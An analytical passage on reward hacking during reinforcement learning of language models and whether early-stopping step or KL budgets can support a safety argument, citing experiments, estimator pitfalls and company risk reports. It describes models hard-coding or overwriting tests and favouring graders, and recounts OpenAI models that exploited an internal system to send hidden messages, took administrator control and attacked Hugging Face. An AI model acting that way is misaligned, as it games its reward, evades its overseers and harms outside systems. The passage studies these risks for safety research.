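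The conversion also works only within one environment. The new recipe must use the same pool of problems, and for the hard-coding loophole the researchers refitted the simulator to runs that had it. Someone must also be able to label the exploit. A simulator fitted to runs with known hacks can't be used to predict when a model will find an unknown one.

### Rare exploits take longer

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often before training can still reach onset later than one that hacks less often. With the hard-coding loophole, the outputs that passed only the visible examples were at first mostly ordinary wrong solutions. Clear hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually dominated.

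*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines the starting rate with a measure of how well the behaviour pays. If a share $p$ of outputs show some behaviour, and their average advantage is $\bar A$, the behaviour gains

$$\Delta\theta = c\,p\,\bar A$$

in log-weight per batch. The advantage is how far an output's reward lies above its group's average, measured in standard deviations. The constant $c$ belongs to the training recipe, and the report's authors fitted it to a single run and reused it when they compared predicted with actual reward gains across 318 runs. In effect, $c$ is an exchange rate for steps, since halving it doubles the number of batches needed for the same change.

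Another of Prime Intellect's experiments gives a rough test of this rule. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different hidden word. Suppose the word is the only thing that makes rewards differ. The rule then implies that the word's log-odds rise by $2c\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ per step, and that the number of steps to get from a starting share $p_0$ to one half is

$$\frac{1}{c}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}}-\sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}\right)\approx\frac{1}{c\sqrt{p_0}}\quad\text{for small }p_0.$$

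A word a hundred times rarer should therefore take about ten times as long. The last two columns below are calculated from the starting shares, with each rule fitted to "midnight". "Constant gain" is the assumption from the two-speed example that log-odds rise by the same amount at every step.

| Hidden word | Share of stories at the start | Steps until half contain it | Constant gain | $c\,p\,\bar A$ rule |
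|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 33 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 41 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 28 | 58 |

The rare words took much longer than constant gains predict, and the second rule fits them better. The idealized GRPO dynamics of Heckel and colleagues predict the opposite, that rare behaviour gains log-odds faster. Part of the delay was probably the wait for the model to sample the words at all. If each step used 128 stories, as the stated batch size suggests, "Tuesday" would appear in only about 18 percent of batches at first.

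These starting shares are also uncertain. The percentages for the three rarest words match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so the true rate for "Tuesday" could easily be several times higher or lower. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rarity only slows a hack down. The data support this for behaviours that appear about once in a thousand outputs, but they don't show what happens to an exploit that starts at one in a million, which a run of ordinary length might never sample.

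Once "silver" started to spread, it went from appearing in almost no texts to appearing in half of them in about 20 steps, so a developer who checks outputs every 50 steps could miss the whole transition.

### Exploits that accompany good answers

Whether an exploit spreads early also depends on which other behaviours it appears with. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against a language-model judge with one known bias at a time. The bias was a bonus for a particular feature, and the bonus was the same size in every run.

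| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset, instruction following | Onset, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | None seen | Step 68 |
| Specific words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| A fixed output format | Step 301 | None seen |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

A 100-step budget would have stopped four of the six hacking runs in time. Wang and colleagues define onset as the point where the biased score has diverged from the unbiased one and the feature is common among high-scoring outputs. Across the 12 pairs of thresholds they tried, onset for the format bias ranged from step 301 to step 443. Step counts from studies with different definitions of onset are therefore hard to compare.

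The best predictor found for how soon a feature took over was how often it appeared in good answers early on. In the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were only about half as high for good answers as for poor ones. For blessing phrases and specific words, the odds were about equal. Within each task, features with a stronger link to good answers took over sooner. If a feature tends to appear in good answers, ordinary training on the task makes it more common, so the bonus applies to more answers. With only three hacking runs per task, this pattern is plausible rather than established.

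*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the same effect with the Price equation from population genetics. According to the equation's main term, a trait's average rises in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success, which corresponds here to reward. The paper's simplest experiment used a policy with a fixed list of actions, where a hidden quality determined the reward. Under GRPO, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer.

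This reasoning also applies to the variety of training tasks. An exploit that works in one environment is reinforced only when that environment comes up, while a strategy such as working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training makes such reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it is very rare at the start. Van der Weij and colleagues (2026) predict the same for training with fixed compute in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. If they are right, a step budget calibrated on a narrow set of tasks may allow too many steps on a broad one.

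### True reward can peak long before onset

In the coding runs of Beigi and colleagues, the model's score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12. Sustained hacking began only around step 164. Between the peak and that onset, the model increasingly wrote solutions that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. These solutions lowered true reward, though they didn't meet the researchers' definition of hacks. A developer who stopped just before the onset of hacking would have trained for about 60 steps too long.

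Beigi and colleagues' probe, a set of questions about known cheating solutions, gives some warning of hacking. The model became good at judging whether solutions were correct around step 27, at predicting the tests' verdict around step 47, and at explaining how cheats got past the tests around step 103. The probe score, the share of cheating solutions for which the model did all three well, reached 35 percent near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. This is early enough to help prevent hacking, but it comes after the peak in true reward.

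The length of the warning also varies. Sustained hacking was about 40 steps away when the probe score was 35 percent, but only about 20 steps away at 55 percent. The researchers also took a model that was already hacking, closed two of its three loopholes and continued training. The model's understanding of the remaining loophole rose only 12 to 17 steps before its use of it.

With the same training budget, models from the same family ended with hack rates of 8 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. A budget that looked safe on the smallest model would have failed badly on the larger two.

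### How far one step moves a policy

Steps are hard to compare across algorithms because they can differ greatly in size. In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) used simulated robots to measure how far a policy moved in each round of training. TRPO, an older algorithm, shrinks every update until its divergence is at most 0.01 nats. AWR makes past actions more likely according to how well they turned out. RGPO, the researchers' own method, reduces the influence of samples whose probabilities differ greatly between the new and old policies. The table gives the average KL divergence per round in nats.

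| Algorithm | One-legged robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| RGPO | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| PPO | 0.043 | 0.409 |
| AWR | 0.085 | 18.85 |

Sun and colleagues describe the range as more than four orders of magnitude. The averages differ by a factor of about 3,800, and the largest single rounds by a factor of 100,000. The extreme case is AWR on the four-legged robot, where the optimizer had stopped working and its policy was useless. Without AWR, the largest factor is about 80. With the same settings, PPO moved nearly ten times as far per round on one robot as on the other.

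The differences were much smaller in their language-model experiment than for the robots. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 rounds at the same learning rate with each method. Over the last 100 rounds, the average divergence from the original model was 0.36 nats with RGPO, 0.43 with PPO and 0.78 with GRPO, the only method without a penalty for diverging. A factor of two is still enough to invalidate a tightly set step budget.

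Even when every step has the same divergence, the total can vary. Suppose a policy picks a number from a normal distribution, and each step shifts the mean enough to diverge by 0.01 nats from the previous policy. Divergence grows with the square of the shift, so 100 steps in the same direction put the policy 100 nats from where it started. If each step goes up or down at random, the expected total is only 1 nat. Gao and colleagues saw divergence grow with the square of the number of steps, as in the same-direction case, in PPO runs without a KL penalty.

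### When the learning rate changes the outcome

In the two-speed example, a faster optimizer reached the same policies sooner, so a step budget could be rescaled. *Wrong the Same Way* describes a case where a higher learning rate leads to different policies. The experiment used a tiny transformer, with about 100,000 parameters, and 64 multiplication problems, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some versions the accepted wrong answer was the same for every problem, and in others each wrong answer worked on only a few problems or just one.

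All the problems train the same weights, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. A wrong answer therefore tends to spread if it works on most problems and to become less common if it works on only a few.

The share of problems an exploit had to work on to take over, rather than die out, depended on the optimizer. With GRPO, the wrong answers' share of accepted answers grew beyond its starting level once the same wrong answer worked on about 27 percent of the problems. With plain gradient descent, about 7 percent was enough. The same exploit can therefore die out under GRPO and take over under plain gradient descent. These thresholds are shares of problems, not steps, so they can't be used to convert one step budget into another.

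The learning rate had a similar effect. The researchers trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, for 400 steps with a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem. At a learning rate of 0.001, the wrong answer's share of accepted answers rose by about 3 percentage points, within the variation between runs. At 0.003, it rose by 60 points. The checker gave nearly the maximum reward in both cases, so neither the step count nor the proxy reward would have distinguished the harmless run from the harmful one.

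When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, the wrong answers' share fell in all ten runs at each of the three lowest learning rates and rose in all ten at each of the two highest. Stopping the faster runs earlier might have helped, but simply rescaling the number of steps cannot turn an increase into a decrease.

The KL penalty had a drawback, because it could also preserve wrong answers that ordinary training would remove. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, ordinary training at a low learning rate nearly eliminated them and reached 98 percent accuracy. A strong penalty kept their share of accepted answers at its starting level, and accuracy reached only 82 percent. The model is far smaller than any useful language model, and it had learned the wrong answers from examples the researchers planted, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems.

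## What a safety argument based on early stopping can claim

A developer who stops training at a calibrated budget is relying on an argument like this:

1. In the tested runs, true reward peaked at budget $B$.
2. The new run uses no more than $B$.
3. True reward in the new run won't peak before $B$.
4. Therefore the new run isn't past its peak.

The conclusion doesn't follow without line 3, the transfer assumption, which is easy to leave out. In the two-speed example, 100 steps was a safe limit for the slower optimizer, but the faster one can stay within that limit and still finish 31 steps after hacking onset.

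If optimization stops before the peak, average true reward is still rising, but this doesn't show that the model is safe. The average can rise even if the model deletes the user's files in 1 of every 1,000 responses, as long as the other responses improve enough, so ruling out rare, severe harm requires a separate argument.

### What breaks when the recipe changes

| What changes | Step budget | KL budget | Assumption that would restore the argument |
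|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Fails, because each step moves the policy a different distance | Holds if the run passes through the same policies | The learning rate affects only speed |
| Outputs sampled per prompt | Fails, because onset can move | Holds unless the larger samples turn up a new exploit | The tested runs had already found every exploit that matters |
| Optimizer | Fails | Fails if the methods gain different amounts of true reward per nat | Both methods have the same true reward at the same KL |
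| Starting policy | Fails | Fails if the new policy is more prone to exploits | The new policy is no likelier to exploit the proxy and no worse at honest work |

All four changes affect the assumption that the budget transfers, but not the original measurement. If the proxy changes, that measurement no longer applies, because the peak was measured with the old proxy.

A developer can partly check the learning-rate assumption by grading outputs from both runs at a few points early in training where their divergences match. Different grades would refute the assumption, but matching grades would only support it, since the grades may still differ later in training.

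The assumption about sampling is harder to check. Suppose an exploit appears once in 100,000 outputs, and a test run draws 16 outputs for each of 64 prompts over 100 steps. The run has a 36 percent chance of never producing the exploit in its 102,400 outputs. With 64 outputs per prompt, the chance is under 2 percent. The run with 16 outputs per prompt could therefore show a late peak because it never sampled the exploit.

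### What repeated runs of one recipe support

If only the random seed changes, the argument works well. Suppose a developer runs the same recipe $m$ times, continues each run past its peak, and sets $B$ at the earliest peak. The new run is one more draw from the same process, so each of the $m+1$ runs is equally likely to peak first. The chance that the new run peaks before $B$ is therefore at most

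$$\frac{1}{m+1}.$$

Nine test runs bring it down to 10 percent, 19 to 5 percent and 99 to 1 percent. The developer doesn't need to know what the exploits are or how the peaks are distributed. Once the calibration exists, enforcing a step limit takes no extra computation.

There is some evidence that shorter training helps with more than the average score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that taught o3 that its grader rewarded different things from those its users wanted. The model increasingly favoured what the grader rewarded as training progressed.

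Calibration can take a lot of compute. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, one run of the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours, so 19 runs would take about 930. A company can do that many runs with a small model, but probably not with its largest, which it may train only once. The test runs also have to go past the peak, which means deliberately training models that exploit the proxy.

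The 5 percent figure applies to each new run, so a team that launches 100 runs under this rule should expect up to five to pass their peaks. The figure no longer applies once someone changes the recipe.

### How much a safety margin costs

When the recipe changes, a developer can use only part of the old budget. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted show roughly how much performance this gives up.

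| Share of the calibrated KL budget used | Gain kept with best-of-n | Gain kept with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 91% | 95% |
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One tenth | 53% | 68% |
| One fifteenth | 45% | 61% |

Halving a KL budget sacrifices little reward, because reward rises slowly near its peak. Halving a step budget sacrifices more. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, half the steps produce only a quarter of the KL. The PPO figures at the bottom of the table are the least certain, because the fitted formula is unreliable at small divergences.

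It is hard to know how large the margin has to be. Halving the budget would cover the difference in divergence between GRPO and PPO that Sun and colleagues found in a language model. It wouldn't cover Wahi's five-output example with the altered proxy, where the best-of-n budget was more than fifteen times too large for exponential tilting. It also wouldn't cover the model that Beigi and colleagues retrained, which first took 164 steps to learn to cheat and later returned to cheating in 22.

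Testing several weak optimizers doesn't establish a safe limit for a stronger one. Suppose three optimizers of increasing strength peak at 12, 11 and 10 nats, each because answers get too long. The trend suggests about 9 nats for the next one, so a limit of 6 appears to leave a wide margin. But the next optimizer discovers how to overwrite the tests, which the base policy does once in 1,000 outputs. That exploit can reach half of all outputs at 2.76 nats, below the limit, and the three earlier peaks contain no information about it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

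Searching the base policy's outputs gives a better basis for a margin. If graders check $N$ random outputs and find no exploits, they can be 95 percent confident that the exploit rate is below about $3/N$. The worst-case bound on an exploit's probability then applies to any optimizer. With 100,000 clean outputs, exploits can't reach half of the new policy's outputs within 4.5 nats. Keeping them below 1 percent, however, requires a budget of about 0.05 nats, and a budget of 10 nats would need about six billion clean outputs just to keep exploits below half. A clean search therefore gives useful protection against exploits that dominate the new policy's outputs, but very little against occasional ones. It also depends on graders recognizing exploits.

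### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What the developer needs | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating for each recipe | Repeated runs, with true reward measured past the peak | 19 runs for a 5 percent risk | The final run differs from the test runs |
| Safety margin | A reason for choosing its size | 5 to 9 percent of the gain for a factor of two, 32 to 47 percent for a factor of ten | A stronger optimizer finds a new exploit |
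| Cap on density ratio or chi-squared | Probabilities of whole outputs under both policies | Rare skills can't spread either | Samples miss rare outputs that have become far more likely |
| Slope test | A limit on how much proxy and true reward disagree, and closely spaced checkpoints | 10 to 44 percent of true reward, on average, in small simulations | The developer underestimates the disagreement |
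| Fresh measurement of true reward | People or trusted models to grade current outputs | About 1,240 graded outputs per checkpoint to detect a 5-point drop | Graders miss the harm |

Fresh measurement is the only one of these that checks the new run's true reward directly, so it needs no transfer assumption. The figure of 1,240 outputs per checkpoint assumes answers graded right or wrong, success rates near one half, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 7,700 outputs per checkpoint. Graders need about 3,000 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

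The developer can detect a peak only after the run has passed it, so they have to save earlier checkpoints to return to. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint also introduces a small bias. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each has 1,240 graded outputs, the highest-scoring one will look about 2.7 points better than it is. Grading the chosen checkpoint again on new outputs removes this bias. The problem is harder to fix if the developer keeps changing the training until the evaluation looks good, because the evaluation has then become another proxy.

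The density-ratio cap is the best choice where the method enforces it automatically, as best-of-n does. Nobody can check the ratio for every possible output of a model trained with policy gradients, so the most practical combination for such a model is probably a calibrated budget with a margin, used to decide when to start grading. If true reward is still rising when the run reaches the limit, the developer can use that measurement to justify continuing.

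### When the logged divergence is wrong

The argument also fails if the run has used more than $B$ without anyone noticing. Training code usually estimates KL from sampled tokens, and *A Comedy of Estimators* compares two common formulas. For a token with probability $\pi$ under the current policy and $\pi_0$ under the base policy, they are

$$K_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0},\qquad K_3=\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}-1-\log\frac{\pi_0}{\pi}.$$

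Both estimators, when summed over each output, give the correct divergence on average if the samples come from the current policy. $K_3$ usually varies less, so developers often prefer it.

Even though $K_3$ is correct on average, its typical reading can be misleading. Suppose the base policy chooses equally between two tokens, and training reduces the probability of one of them to one in a million. The true divergence is 0.69 nats, which $K_1$ gives practically every time. $K_3$ nearly always gives 0.19, because the other 0.50 comes from readings of about 500,000 that occur once in a million samples. Over twenty such tokens, the true divergence would be 13.9 nats, but the logged $K_3$ total would usually be 3.9. Real policies rarely change this sharply at a token, but training can produce concentrated changes, which $K_3$ tends to underreport. Calculating the divergence from the full next-token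 distribution at each position avoids the problem.

Old samples cause another error. Many large training systems keep updating the policy while older versions are still generating outputs. If the code averages $K_1$ over those outputs without correcting for their age, the result is the old policy's divergence from the base minus its divergence from the new policy. The result therefore can't exceed the old policy's true divergence from the base, even if the new policy has moved much farther. For example, suppose an exploit appears in one in 1,000 of the base model's outputs, half of the old policy's and two-thirds of the new policy's. The logged divergence is 2.70 nats, but the new policy's true divergence is 3.97. Averaging over fresh outputs from the new policy fixes this.

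A KL penalty is even less reliable as a record of distance, because its effect depends on where the code applies it. *A Comedy of Estimators* tested both formulas in two places, subtracting the penalty from the reward or adding it directly to the training loss.

| Formula and position | Gradient | Result when training on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Correct on average | Stable, and the best accuracy |
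| $K_1$ in the loss | Zero on average | Like having no penalty, or unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable, with lower accuracy |

The results come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained on fresh samples from the current policy. At a penalty coefficient of 0.05, using $K_1$ in the reward instead of $K_3$ in the loss improved the Qwen model's accuracy on college science questions by an average of 19 percent in relative terms. The experiments didn't test whether either version prevents overoptimization.

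GRPO uses $K_3$ in the loss, which in effect penalizes forward KL at each token and only weakly restrains a new exploit. Suppose an exploit depends on a single token and starts in one of every 1,000 outputs. When it reaches half of all outputs, a true KL penalty pushes down its log-odds about 3.5 times as hard as $K_3$ in the loss does with the same coefficient. $K_3$ pushes harder only once the exploit passes about 89 percent of outputs. Copying a penalty coefficient from one codebase to another therefore doesn't copy the divergence budget, even if the rest of the recipe is identical.

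### What developers rely on in practice

Developers who train reasoning models have an incentive to weaken the KL penalty. In the *Comedy of Estimators* experiments with the two stable versions, accuracy rose as the coefficient fell. A small penalty did prevent instability when models trained on outputs from much older versions of themselves. However, periodically resetting the reference model can close the gap between training with and without a penalty. DeepSeek-R1's training also used resets. After a reset, the logged KL no longer measures the total distance from the original model.

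Developers also fix exploits and continue training. Rogero recounts how OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. After a crash in early July exposed this, OpenAI revoked the access, patched the weaknesses and resumed training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards attacked the AI company Hugging Face over the internet. A stopping point calibrated on a fresh model wouldn't have applied to the resumed run, because the starting policy had already learned to look for exploits.

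After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Slowing down gives people more time to inspect a run, but it is early stopping only if the run also ends after fewer steps or at a smaller divergence. The main mitigations in Rogero's review are making tests harder to exploit, monitoring models' written reasoning, and inoculation prompting, which means telling a model during training that it may exploit the reward, so that doing so doesn't teach it to disobey instructions.

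Anthropic's risk reports also rely mainly on evidence other than early stopping. The August 2026 report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post, summarizes the report's argument about misalignment as eight claims. The most important is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Others are based on tests of the models' behaviour, on monitoring, and on the many things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe. In the post's summary, none of the eight depends on having stopped training early.

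One part of the argument is that earlier models trained in similar ways showed no severe, pervasive misalignment, so the new ones probably don't have it either. This inference does need a transfer assumption of its own because, as with a stopping budget, it works only if greater capability doesn't bring an abrupt change. The argument has other support, though, because Anthropic also tests the new models directly.

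An argument from limited optimization could also apply to the tests themselves. In its discussion of the alignment assessment, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". According to the forum post, the August report likewise states that training is unlikely to have overfitted the models to the assessment. If a company uses an assessment only to pick one of eight finished models, the best-of-n cap guarantees that the chosen model is at most eight times as likely as a random candidate to have a hidden flaw. But if the company revises its training after each failed assessment, the number of candidates no longer limits how much optimization has taken place.

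All these arguments depend on the company knowing what its training process did. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at that model's capability level, but that the same rigour wouldn't be good enough for more capable models.

METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed some of this reasoning. In March it reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and found the evidence generally clear, but said that more analysis would help in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic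 Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Cotra argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardized safety claims that outsiders can verify. A calibrated stopping rule could provide one, since a company could publish the recipe, the number of test runs, the measured peaks and the final budget. But the claim would cover only average performance under that recipe. An argument that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe covers more, because evaluators can test the finished model whichever optimizer produced it. However, they have to repeat the tests for each more capable model, and the argument fails once a model can cause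 a catastrophe.
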